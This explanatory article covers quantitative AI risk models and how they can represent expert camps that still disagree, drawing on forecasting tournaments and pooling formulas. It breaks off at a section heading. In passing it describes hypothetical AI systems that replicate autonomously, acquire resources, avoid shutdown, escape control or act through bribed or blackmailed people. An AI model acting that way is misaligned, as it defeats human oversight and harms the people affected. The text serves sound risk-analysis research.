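# How quantitative AI risk models can represent experts who still disagree

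## What disagreement about AI risk is left after experts have argued it out?

A quantitative AI risk model splits a feared outcome, such as an AI catastrophe, into smaller events, assigns each a probability or quantity, and calculates an overall risk. Engineers build similar models for nuclear power stations, using decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail. Most of the events in a model of AI catastrophe have never happened, so the numbers have to come from expert judgment. Some experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century more than a hundred times higher than others do.

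Discussion does not always resolve experts' disagreement about AI risk. In 2023, researchers had experts argue it through for eight weeks, and two camps remained. A camp here is a group of experts whose estimates cluster together and stay apart from another group's after both have exchanged arguments. What the two camps still disagreed about matters to anyone combining their estimates in one model.

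### How a chain of events becomes a number

In a small example with invented numbers, a modeller wants to estimate the chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack blacks out a large city within five years. An AI system good enough to help must become available (50%), somebody must try to use it this way (25%), and the attack must work (16%). The 25% and the 16% are conditional probabilities, meaning that each assumes the earlier events have happened. The modeller can therefore multiply all three numbers to get a risk of 2% (0.5 × 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.02). Each step that needs an estimate is called a node.

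Nobody knows for certain that the chance of success is 16%. Suppose the expert finds any value between 10% and 40% equally plausible for the chance of an attempt, and any value between 2% and 30% for the chance that it succeeds. Modellers handle such ranges by repeated random sampling, known as the Monte Carlo method. A computer draws one value independently from each range, multiplies them together and by the 50%, stores the answer, and repeats this many thousands of times. The average is still 2%, but half the answers fall below about 1.7%, and nine in ten lie between roughly 0.4% and 4.5%. The modeller can therefore see how far the expert's uncertainty could shift the result.

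The example contains two kinds of uncertainty. The expert does not know whether the success rate is nearer 2% or 30%, and better information could narrow that range. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. Even someone who knew the rate was exactly 16% could not predict whether the next attack would succeed. This is aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance in the world itself. The two are hard to separate for something that can happen at most once, like human extinction. But experts who give very different chances of extinction know or assume different things about the same world, so a modeller would normally treat their disagreement as epistemic.

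Sampling is straightforward when each node has one range, but several experts give several ranges, and these differ widely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which describes a regular survey of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, attributes about half of the total variance in their forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and the other half to disagreement between experts. A modeller who sampled only from one typical panellist's ranges would miss the disagreement.

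### The 2022 tournament and the 2023 rematch

The split was clear in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included domain experts and "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate forecasts. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 3% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. Participants had an incentive to share persuasive arguments, but neither group persuaded the other much. The two groups have since done about equally well on the tournament's short-term questions, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

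Some readers blamed the format. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the case for AI risk before, and that a couple of months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions was too little to absorb it. So the Institute tried again with fewer people and more time. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an "adversarial collaboration" that ran through April and May 2023. Opponents in this format have to show that they can state each other's views fairly, then look together for evidence that would change their minds. A peer-reviewed article on the study appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

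The organisers recruited 22 people with widely differing views. The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, who had all put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field well, and the organisers expected each of them to forecast more than 10%. Many of them were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. In the tournament, the experts' median forecast for extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'. The ratio of more than a hundred comes from comparing groups chosen for their opposing views, so it doesn't measure how many experts hold either view or one in between.

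The participants debated whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse so deep that, for at least a million years, world output stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million. For eight weeks they read, forecast and argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each had a video call with a member of the other group, and both had to summarise the other's position. The skeptics also read a series of essays on AI risk by Holden Karnofsky, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

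| | Median, start | Median, end | Mean, start | Mean, end | Range, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Skeptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The ratio between the medians fell from 250 to about 170, and little of even this small change came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously in the months after the release of GPT-4. Only one gave a reason that sounds like something learned from an argument, which was a better understanding of how often other species have died out since humans arose. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them, excluding one who had mistyped the first forecast.

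At the end, the highest estimate among the skeptics was 2% and the lowest among the concerned participants was 2.4%, so the two groups did not overlap. The skeptics' own estimates differed by as much as a factor of 20,000, far more than the factor separating the two groups' medians. A modeller who uses a single "skeptical" value therefore hides a lot of disagreement, at least when ratios are what matter.

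### Why the arguments moved so few people

Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence that the disagreement does not come from the two groups misunderstanding each other's arguments. In a final survey, they asked everyone for the best arguments on each side. The skeptics argued that extinction requires many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that theory should not count for much without real examples. The concerned group's summary of that case was nearly identical. The skeptics summarized the concerned group's case almost as well, naming fast progress, the difficulty of alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) and commercial pressure to be careless. Lack of engagement is not a convincing explanation either, since each person put in 25 to 100 hours of work.

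None of the skeptics' summaries included the concerned group's argument that *survival* would require many things to go right, as a reader pointed out under the Forecasting Research Institute's post about the study. This omission bears directly on how each side would draw a risk model.

If the two groups understood each other, they may have disagreed only because they expected different things of the next few years, in which case events would resolve the disagreement. The participants and organisers proposed about 250 candidate "cruxes", short-term questions whose answers might change people's minds. They turned the best into forecasting questions, nearly all with a deadline of 2030. For each question, participants estimated the probability of a yes and the probability of existential catastrophe if the answer was yes.

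One of the best questions for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that leading models could replicate autonomously, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The skeptic and the concerned participant in the median pair on this question were 22.7 percentage points apart. A yes would widen the gap to about 30 points, because the concerned participant would become much more worried and the skeptic hardly more worried at all, while a no would narrow it to about 19. Weighing the two outcomes by their likelihood, Rosenberg and colleagues expect the answer to close about 5% of the gap, or a little over one percentage point. Most of that comes from the chance that testers don't find these abilities and the concerned participant becomes somewhat less worried.

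It could hardly have been much more, because on any topic, a consistent forecaster's estimate today must equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. A skeptic at 0.1% therefore cannot see more than a 10% chance of meeting evidence that would raise the figure to 1%, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%, so people this sure do not expect to change their minds. The study asked about each crux separately, so nobody knows how far several surprises together would move either group.

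Some news would drive the two groups further apart. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates of catastrophe by 2030, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6% and the median skeptic's would not change. But both groups thought this unlikely, and if it didn't happen, the concerned median would rise to about 32%, so in expectation the answer would widen the gap. The skeptics' most informative question was also about experts on their own side: whether the median superforecaster would come to put the probability of extinction from AI at 5% or more. Each side trusts its own experts, which makes it less likely that a respected third party could settle the disagreement.

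What the study found in place of misunderstanding was disagreement about the long run. Rosenberg and colleagues name four drivers:

- how long it will take until AI far exceeds humans in every relevant field;
- how commonly AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction;
- whether killing every human would remain difficult for an advanced AI;
- how well society will respond to the danger.

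These disagreements reflected different starting points. The skeptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, so they asked for strong evidence of a sudden break. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones, as with large mammals on most continents, so they asked for strong evidence of safety. They were also readier to trust a theoretical argument with many steps. One reader of the Institute's post offered the plausible explanation that this need not reflect a general preference for such arguments, because people who predict a departure from all precedent have to argue in many steps.

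This kind of stubbornness also appears outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in such collaborations, found that they rarely gave up their original theory. About 34% reported some change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated.

### Exchanges and surveys since 2023

Members of a second pair of camps met in July 2025 at a two-day workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. One camp included a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research automates itself and superintelligence follows within years. The other included a co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, which predicts that AI will spread gradually, as electricity did. Members of both camps wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk that November.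 It reports that they looked for strongly held disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none, but still disagreed "wildly" about the long term. The same pattern had appeared in 2023 among different people, who included superforecasters.

*When AI Builds AI*, CSET's own workshop report (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), is more pessimistic about what evidence can settle. A key finding, which Jang quotes at length in *Underdetermination at the frontier*, is that data will hardly make it possible to tell in advance which of two clusters of views on the automation of AI research is correct. If so, a modeller cannot count on the disagreement being resolved before the model has to be used.

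No exercise published in 2026 appears to have repeated the 2023 format, but there are 2026 surveys, in which people answer separately without having to argue. In April and May, the median expert and the median superforecaster on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel both gave an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outdoes strong professionals at almost all desk work at an affordable price, will exist before 2100. Assuming it arrives, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On a ten-point scale of AI's expected impact by 2040, the gap between the groups had fallen from 0.36 to 0.17 points in nine months, mostly because the superforecasters' estimates rose.

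A later wave, in May and June, covered harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, the median expert said 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The Institute gives no matching figure for superforecasters, and the panel does not track two opposed camps, so these results don't show whether the camps have converged on catastrophe. Agreement about timing is a poor guide to agreement about catastrophe. The two groups of 2023 also agreed that AI better than humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work would arrive by 2100, with medians of 88% and 90%, but their final estimates for existential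 catastrophe differed by a factor of 170.

### What kind of split is left

That last comparison shows the simplest form of disagreement, in which both camps accept the same node but give it different values. In a two-step model, powerful AI could arrive by 2100 and then, given its arrival, cause an existential catastrophe. The concerned group's medians imply a probability of about 23% for the second step (0.20 ÷ 0.88), while the skeptics' imply about 0.13% (0.0012 ÷ 0.90). This calculation is rough because medians from separate questions need not fit together, but it places almost all of the disagreement in the second step. The METR question is another example, with a median probability of a yes of 25% in one group and 1% in the other.

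Often, however, the camps would not draw the same model. Skeptics described extinction as requiring a long series of steps, all of which must happen, and concerned participants said the same of survival. This difference in *structure* can affect the result more than any difference in the probabilities assigned to the steps. With five independent steps, each with a probability of 50%, the risk is about 3% if all five must go wrong to cause a catastrophe, but about 97% if all five must go right to avoid one.

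A node can also appear in one camp's model and be missing from the other's. Several skeptics thought AI could not threaten humanity without great advances in robotics, whereas some concerned participants thought it could act through computer systems, or through people it had bribed or blackmailed. Members of the same camp can also disagree, so one model per camp is not always enough. When asked how the risk would change if AI brought world economic growth above 15% in a year by 2070, ten of the 22 participants said it would increase, eight said it would decrease and four said it would stay the same. The concerned group was divided six to five over the direction of the effect.

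The remaining possibility is that people are answering different questions. Rosenberg and colleagues asked both groups about several bad *outcomes*, and the size of the split depended heavily on which one they asked about:

| Outcome | Concerned median | Skeptical median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | about 170 |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 |
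| Any of a set of severe harms before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | about 5 |
| Any of the same set within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |

Severe harms include extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average human well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale. The two groups gave similar estimates of the total risk over a thousand years, but they spread it very differently over time. The concerned group put nearly all of it before 2100, while the skeptics put 12% on the following century and 20% on the eight centuries after that. The median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics.

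The groups also differ on which harms they think are likely. The skeptics' median probability of AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100 was 0.02%, compared with 12% for the other group. But the skeptics gave a higher probability to a large drop in well-being through human misuse of AI, at 4% against 2%. The same 22 people's estimates would therefore produce a small split in a model that counts any severe harm over a millennium, and a very large one in a model of extinction this century.

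Whichever kind of split it is, the modeller has four options. The first is pooling, which uses a formula to combine the camps' probabilities into a single number, either at each node or at the end. The second is to build a worldview branch for each camp, which is a complete version of the model with that camp's values and, if necessary, its structure. The third is to give each branch a mixture weight between 0 and 1, with the weights summing to 1, and compute an overall risk from the weighted branches. The fourth is to publish both camps' results side by side and let the people who must act on them decide how much each camp should count.

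## What happens when two camps are pooled into one number?

Pooling is the quickest of the four options because it leaves the modeller with one figure to carry forward. But there are several pooling formulas, and they give very different results when estimates are this far apart. The two camps' final medians for existential catastrophe by 2100 were 20% and 0.12%, a ratio of about 170 to 1. Standard formulas combine these into anything from 10% down to 0.03%, a ratio of more than 300 to 1, so the choice of formula can change the answer more than the choice of camp.

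### Four formulas applied to 20% and 0.12%

The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic average of the probabilities. If the two estimates are p₁ and p₂ and the first has weight w, the pooled probability is w × p₁ + (1 − w) × p₂. With equal weights, estimates of 20% and 0.12% give (20% + 0.12%) ÷ 2, or 10.06%.

The other formulas work on odds, the probability of a yes divided by the probability of a no. A probability of 20% means odds of 0.25 (1 to 4), and 0.12% means odds of about 0.0012 (1 to 832). The logarithmic pool takes the weighted geometric average of the odds, o₁^w × o₂^(1−w), which at equal weights is the square root of their product. Here the pooled odds are 1 to 58, a probability of 1.7%. The name comes from an equivalent method, averaging the logarithms of the odds.

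A third formula multiplies the two camps' odds without taking a root. This gives odds of about 1 to 3,300, or 0.03%. The result is lower than either camp's own estimate because the formula treats 50% as neutral, so it counts two estimates below 50% as separate pieces of evidence against the event.

Extremizing raises the pooled odds to a power greater than one, which pushes the probability away from one half. People usually do this after taking the geometric mean of the odds. With two estimates, that mean is the square root of the product of the odds, so a power of 2 gives back the product.

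| Formula, equal weights | Pooled odds or probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | (p₁ + p₂) ÷ 2 | 10.06% |
| Logarithmic pool | odds = √(o₁ × o₂) | 1.7% |
| Logarithmic pool, extremized with power 1.5 | odds = (√(o₁ × o₂))^1.5 | 0.23% |
| Multiplied odds | odds = o₁ × o₂ | 0.03% |

The concerned camp's estimate accounts for 10 of the linear pool's 10.06 percentage points, or 99.4%. The skeptics affect the result mainly by holding half the weight, which halves the concerned camp's 20%. If the skeptical median were a hundred times lower, the linear pool would fall from 10.06% to 10.00%, while the logarithmic pool would fall from 1.7% to 0.17%. If the concerned median doubled to 40%, the linear pool would nearly double, while the logarithmic pool would rise only to 2.8%.

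The logarithmic pool is also more sensitive to how the modeller summarises each camp. Replacing the camps' median forecasts with their means (23.8% and 0.46%) raises the linear pool from about 10% to 12%, but more than doubles the logarithmic pool, to 3.7%.

### Which formula fits people who have read the same arguments?

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) describes, for each formula, a situation in which it gives exactly the right probability. Averaging is right when the two numbers describe alternative cases, only one of which holds. Their example is an ambiguous question about "Cambridge". If a claim has a 30% chance of being true of the English city and an 80% chance of being true of the one in Massachusetts, and both readings are equally likely, the chance that it is true is 55%. If one reading is more likely, each number must be weighted by the probability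 of its reading.

Multiplying the odds is right when two reports rest on separate evidence about the same case. Suppose one model examines an image, another examines the accompanying text, and each moves from a 50% prior to 80%. The correct combined probability is 94%, because each used evidence the other didn't have. This requires that both reports be calibrated (events given 80% happen 80% of the time), that both start from the same prior probability, and that the two pieces of evidence be independent given the true answer. If the shared prior isn't 50%, the modeller has to divide the product by the prior odds, because both reports already include them.

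Two camps that spent eight weeks on the same arguments don't meet these conditions. Much of their evidence is shared, and Rosenberg and colleagues traced the disagreement largely to different starting points, so there is no shared prior to divide out. The result would also depend heavily on whatever prior the modeller assumed. The combined figure for the two camps would be 0.27% with a shared prior of 10%, 2.9% with a prior of 1%, and 20% with a prior of 0.12%.

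The logarithmic pool is harder to match to the two camps. Tammet and colleagues show that it is exact when two people have separate evidence and both overstate what it justifies by doubling their log-odds. It is also exact when both reports repeat the same evidence. In that second case, calibrated people with the same prior would report the same number, so the arithmetic average would be exact too. The case therefore doesn't show how to combine 20% with 0.12%, even though it seems to resemble the two camps.

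If the camps hold rival views of the world and one of those views is roughly right, though both could be wrong, a modeller who doesn't know which one can treat them as alternative cases and average over them. The average should use each camp's estimate *on the assumption that its own view is right*, but forecasters normally report a figure that already allows for being wrong. Suppose a concerned participant would say 25% if certain of the concerned view but gives the skeptics a one-in-five chance of being right. That person reports about 20%, and a modeller who averages that figure with the skeptics' 0.12% counts the skeptical view twice.

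The philosophers Dietrich and List are less favourable to averaging. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, they hold that averaging, or linear pooling, can be justified on procedural grounds, as a fair way to give everyone a say, but not on epistemic grounds, as a way to get the most accurate belief from the group's information. They find epistemic grounds for geometric and multiplicative pooling, and the choice between those two depends on what information people share. This conflicts less than it seems to with the Cambridge example, where the two numbers answer different questions, one for each city, and averaging them is ordinary probability theory. Dietrich and List are concerned with people who give opinions on the same question. Whether averaging is defensible for AI risk therefore depends on whether a camp's forecast is more like an opinion about the world or the output of a model that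 may not apply.

### What the wrong formula costs

Tammet and colleagues also measured the loss from a mismatch. They ran simulations of 100,000 rounds each, in which a gambler bets all their money at even odds every round, splitting it between yes and no in proportion to the pooled probability. The money grows fastest, on average, when that probability is correct. The table shows the growth lost per round in bits, where losing one bit means ending up with half as much money.

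| How the simulation produced the two reports | Averaging | Geometric mean of odds | Multiplied odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative cases | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 |
| Independent evidence, prior of 50% | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 |
| Independent evidence, log-odds doubled | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 |

A gambler who averages when multiplying is right loses 0.089 bits a round, and so has only 1/478 of the possible winnings after 100 rounds. Another test used reports that each drew on one shared observation and one private one, which is probably closer to two camps that have read most of the same material. The right correction in that test depended on what each person had seen, so no single setting of the log-odds formula was exact, and the best one lost 0.044 bits a round.

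The near-tie in the first row depends on the reports not being too extreme, so we can't rely on it for AI risk. If averaging is right for 20% and 0.12%, using the geometric mean instead would lose 0.14 bits by the same measure, about 70 times the loss in the table. Multiplying the odds would lose 0.71 bits.

Ordinary accuracy tests can also fail to distinguish the formulas. Tammet and colleagues prove that all three formulas fall on the same side of 50% for any pair of estimates, so a test that only counts correct yes-or-no calls will never separate them. But people would act on a chance of extinction below 50%. A government that acts on a 5% risk would act if its analysts averaged the two camps' estimates, but not if they took the geometric mean.

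### Properties that no formula combines

Another way to choose a pooling formula is to list the requirements a sensible one should meet and see which formula meets them, but reasonable requirements conflict with each other.

One requirement is that the answer shouldn't depend on how finely the modeller divides the outcomes. Suppose the concerned camp's 20% consists of 12% for extinction and 8% for an irreversible collapse, and the skeptics' 0.12% consists of 0.02% and 0.10% (an invented split). Linear pooling gives 6.01% and 4.05%, which still add up to 10.06%. Logarithmic pooling over the three outcomes (extinction, collapse, neither) gives a total of 1.5% for the two catastrophes, compared with 1.7% when there were only two outcomes, even though nobody's beliefs have changed. McConway showed in 1981 that this requirement leads to linear pooling. If the pooled probability of an event may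 depend only on people's probabilities for that event, and the formula must keep any figure on which everyone agrees, then with three or more possible outcomes the formula has to be a weighted arithmetic average.

The formulas also differ in how they treat an estimate of exactly zero. If the concerned camp says 20% and one skeptic says 0%, the linear pool is 10%, but the logarithmic pool and the multiplied odds are both zero. In those two formulas, one person's 0% overrides everyone else's estimates, however many there are. If somebody else says 100%, both formulas are undefined because they require dividing zero by zero.

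The remaining requirement concerns new evidence. Suppose a warning sign appears that both camps consider ten times more likely if a catastrophe is coming (50%) than if it is not (5%). Each camp should multiply its odds by ten, which takes the concerned camp from 20% to 71% and the skeptics from 0.12% to 1.2%. The logarithmic pool of the updated figures is 14.8%, and pooling before updating gives the same result. With the linear pool, the order matters, since updating first gives 36% and pooling first gives 53%. Statisticians call a rule externally Bayesian if the order makes no difference. Genest's 1984 theorem shows that, under some technical conditions, the rules with this property are the weighted logarithmic pools.

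Multiplying the odds also fails this test, because it counts the shared warning once for each camp. But it is the only one of the three formulas that passes a second test, in which only one camp sees the warning. Updating that camp's estimate before multiplying then gives the same result as updating the pooled estimate afterward.

| Property | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Multiplied odds |
|---|---|---|---|
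| Same answer however finely outcomes are listed | Yes | No | No |
| Nobody can force the result to zero alone | Yes | No | No |
| Order doesn't matter for evidence everyone sees | No | Yes | No |
| Order doesn't matter for evidence one person sees | No | No | Yes |

The conflict extends beyond these three candidates. By McConway's result, only weighted averages have the first property and also preserve any figure on which all the experts agree. A weighted average passes the shared-evidence test only if one expert has all the weight, so the only kind of rule that satisfies both demands copies a single expert and ignores the others.

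A good defence of the linear pool is that the weights shouldn't have stayed at one half. The concerned camp had given the warning sign a 14% chance, and the skeptics had given it 5%. A modeller who treats the camps as rival hypotheses should therefore now weight the concerned camp over the skeptics by 14 to 5, or about 73% to 27%. Averaging the camps' updated estimates of 71% and 1.2% with those weights gives 53%, the same figure that pooling first gave. So the failure disappears once evidence can change the weights as well as the estimates. But the initial weights then become claims about the world that somebody has to justify.

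### The dispute over "Dissolving AI Risk"

The headline result of one much-discussed risk model depended largely on the choice of mean. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (Bates, 2022, also published under the pen name Froolow) estimated the chance that, if somebody builds artificial general intelligence, an out-of-control AI would cause a catastrophe. The essay was entered in a contest in which the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, offered prizes for changing its mind about AI. The Fund's own central estimate was 15%, and it had given 3% as an example of a figure that would substantially change its plans.

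Bates took a six-step chain of events from a 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith and asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk for a probability at each step. Fourteen of them described themselves as at least marginally expert. In each of 5,000 runs, a Monte Carlo simulation then drew one person's answer at random for each step and multiplied the answers together. About half of the resulting risks were below 3%, but about 5% were 50% or higher. Low answers kept the risk down because later steps can't raise the product. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% give about 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% doesn't change that.

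To summarise the 5,000 results, Bates took the geometric mean of their odds and reported 1.6%, well under the Fund's 3%. Readers pointed out that the arithmetic mean of the same results was about 9.7%, which is fairly close to what the Fund already believed. The survey, the chain and the simulation were identical in both cases. (Pooling the answers at each step, before running the chain, gave yet another figure, 18.7%.)

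Jaime Sevilla recommended the geometric mean of odds as the default for combining forecasts. His strongest argument is that the arithmetic mean neglects information. If an outsider gives an event a 10% chance and a well-informed insider gives it 1 in 1,000, the arithmetic mean is about 5%. It is still about 5% if the insider says 1 in 10,000, a much stronger claim. The geometric mean of odds falls from 1.04% to 0.33%. Sevilla also cited the method's externally Bayesian property and its track record. In a study with 1,300 forecasters and 69 geopolitical questions, the geometric mean of odds beat both the arithmetic mean and the median, and an extremized version did better still.

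A reader then compared the formulas on about 850 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Without other adjustments, the geometric mean of odds had an average squared error of 0.130, against 0.138 for the arithmetic mean (lower is better). Extremizing with a power of 2.5 made the forecasts slightly worse, while a power of 1.5 improved them on recent questions, and it's hard to know the right power in advance. Extremizing helps if each forecaster has been too cautious, for instance because each lacks something the others know. There is less reason to expect such caution from forecasters who have spent eight weeks sharing their arguments.

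These results are some evidence, but little of it applies to the two camps. Critics noted that the geometric mean usually gives more extreme results than the arithmetic mean, so it would do well with any group of underconfident forecasters, whatever its other merits. When Sevilla tuned the extremizing separately for each formula, the geometric mean kept a small lead on one scoring rule and tied on the other. None of the questions was about an event that can happen only once, with forecasters split into two groups whose estimates differed by more than a hundredfold.

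The philosopher Toby Ord replied with a choice between a sure benefit of 10 and a gamble that pays 500 with a probability that one expert puts at 10% and another at 0.1%. The arithmetic mean, 5.05%, makes the gamble worth about 25, which is better than the sure benefit. The geometric mean, about 1%, makes it worth only about 5. If the second expert instead says 0.0000001%, the arithmetic mean barely changes, but the geometric mean falls so far that the gamble would not be worth taking even for a prize a thousand times larger. Ord found this absurd when one of the two experts still thinks the chance is 10%. Some people doubted that a sensible expert would give such a tiny figure. Ord answered that scientists often do, because they report the output of a calculation without allowing for the chance that the calculation is wrong. The lowest skeptical forecast in the 2023 study was 0.0001%, and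 pooling it with 20% by the geometric mean gives 0.05%.

Ord did not conclude that the arithmetic mean is always right. If two experts put an institution's yearly chance of failing at 10% and 0.1%, they expect it to last about 10 years and 1,000 years, an average of 505 years. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities implies only about 20 years, and the geometric mean about 100. The quantity a modeller should average depends on what the pooled number is for. Ord also gave a case in which all the formulas above fail. Someone deals a jack, a queen and a king to three players, and the king wins. The first two players look at their own cards, and each says the third player has a 50% chance. Neither would say this while holding the king, so the third player is certain to win, but the formulas all return 50%.

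*Average probabilities, not log odds* favors the arithmetic mean when one expert says 10%, another says 1%, and the listener has no idea which to trust. The arithmetic mean is then 5.5% and the geometric mean is 3.2%, a difference few people would object to. The choice matters much more when the estimates differ a hundredfold.

In Bates's case, the arithmetic mean is the right one for deciding what odds to bet at. About 5% of the simulated worlds had a risk of at least 50%, and those worlds alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall chance of catastrophe, so the total can't be 1.6% if the simulation is taken at face value. A reader who worked for the foundation behind the contest illustrated the practical point with a bet that wins $80 or loses $20, where the chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The overall chance is 25%, so the bet gains $5 on average, but someone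 who used the geometric mean of odds (9%) would turn it down.

Bates conceded that there was a case for the arithmetic mean, but cared more about the spread of results than about either summary. The essay's point about the spread still holds. Most of the simulated worlds can be fairly safe even if the overall risk is near 10%, because the few dangerous worlds account for most of the risk.

Sevilla came to accept that the arithmetic mean is right for estimates that start from mutually exclusive assumptions, but kept the geometric mean as a best guess for pooling forecasts from people who have already weighed everything, including each other's views. Tammet and colleagues drew a similar distinction in 2026. The two camps don't fit neatly into either case, because they gave all-things-considered forecasts but reached them from rival assumptions. For a decision maker who can't tell which camp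 is right, the arithmetic mean still looks like the better single number, mainly because its weights have a clear meaning and it doesn't collapse when one person is overconfident.

### What a single number leaves out

A pooled risk of 10% could come from two camps at 20% and 0.12%, or from two experts who both said 10%. In the first case, finding out which camp is right would either double the estimate or cut it to almost zero. Suppose one in five electricians in a neighbourhood does faulty work, and a house has a 50% chance of fire each year if its wiring is faulty and a 1% chance if it is sound. The average risk is about 11%. A homeowner who knew only that average might buy expensive insurance, but one who knew both figures would first find out who did the wiring.

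The pooled number also doesn't show which research could change each camp's estimate. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group's most informative questions tended to be about alignment and alignment research, while the skeptics' tended to be about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. Research that would change one camp's estimate might therefore leave the other's unchanged.

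The pooled number isn't much of a compromise either. The geometric result of 1.7% falls within the range of the skeptics' individual forecasts, which went up to 2%. The arithmetic result of 10% falls within the concerned group's range, which began at 2.4%. With either formula, the camp whose range excludes the result could fairly object that the method favors the other side.

A modeller can avoid some of this loss by pooling whole probability distributions rather than single figures. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (Shaffer and Voicu, 2026) does this in a model of how often attackers will exploit an organisation's software. It asks experts how well each security control works, turns each answer into a distribution and combines the distributions in a linear pool. If the experts disagree, the pooled curve can keep a separate peak for each group. But the next calculation needs a single effectiveness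 rate, so the model uses the lowest of four averages of the curve, and the disagreement isn't carried into later steps.

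## Should camps be combined before or after the model is run?

A modeller who wants to average the two camps can either average their estimates at each node and run the model once, or build a worldview branch for each camp, run both and average the outputs. The two procedures can give very different results, even with the same estimates and equal weights.

### The same estimates, averaged at two different points

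Suppose an AI catastrophe requires three steps: developers build an AI system with dangerous goals, the system escapes their control, and nobody stops it before the harm becomes irreversible. The conditional probabilities below are invented, but each camp's probabilities multiply to its final median from 2023.

| | Dangerous system | Escapes control | Nobody stops it | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
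| Concerned | 80% | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Skeptical | 10% | 12% | 10% | 0.12% |
| Average of the two | 45% | 31% | 30% | 10.06% |

A modeller who averages the camps at each node and multiplies the averages in the bottom row (45% × 31% × 30%) gets a risk of about 4.2%, less than half the figure from averaging the camps' outputs.

Multiplying the node averages is equivalent to tossing a coin at every step to decide whose estimate to use. Three tosses have eight possible outcomes. In one, the concerned camp supplies all three numbers, for a risk of 20%, and in another the skeptics do, for 0.12%. The other six mix the camps and give between 0.5% and 4.8%. One of these mixtures, for example, combines the concerned camp's fear of dangerous goals with the skeptics' confidence that people would stop the system. The concerned camp's full argument gets an eighth of the weight instead of half, and three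 quarters of the weight goes to combinations that neither camp proposed.

The error can also go the other way. Suppose a model has two steps, and one camp gives them probabilities of 90% and 10% while the other gives 10% and 90%. Both camps put the total risk at 9%. Averaging the camps at each step gives 50% and 50%, for a total risk of 25%, nearly three times what either camp believes. Choosing a camp by coin toss at each step would give the same average, and most of that 25% comes from the case where both steps get 90%, a combination both camps would reject.

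Both errors come from the correlation of a camp's answers across steps. In the three-step chain, the camp with the higher answer at one step also has the higher answer at the next. The node averages discard that pattern, so the result is too low. In the two-step example, the camp that is higher at one step is lower at the other, and the result is too high. For two steps with probabilities p and q, the size of the error is exact:

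average of (p × q) = (average of p) × (average of q) + covariance of p and q

Here, one camp's estimate is 0.4 above the average at one step and 0.4 below it at the other, and the reverse is true for the other camp. The covariance is therefore −0.16, and 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09.

If the camps disagree at only one step of a chain, the covariance is zero and the order makes no difference. The 2023 estimates are close to this case when a modeller splits them into the arrival of powerful AI and a catastrophe given its arrival, because the camps nearly agreed about arrival. Averaging the camps' estimates at each of those two steps gives 10.2%, while averaging their final outputs gives 10.06%. The order starts to matter when the modeller breaks the second step into smaller ones and the camps disagree at several of them.

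### When node averages can be right

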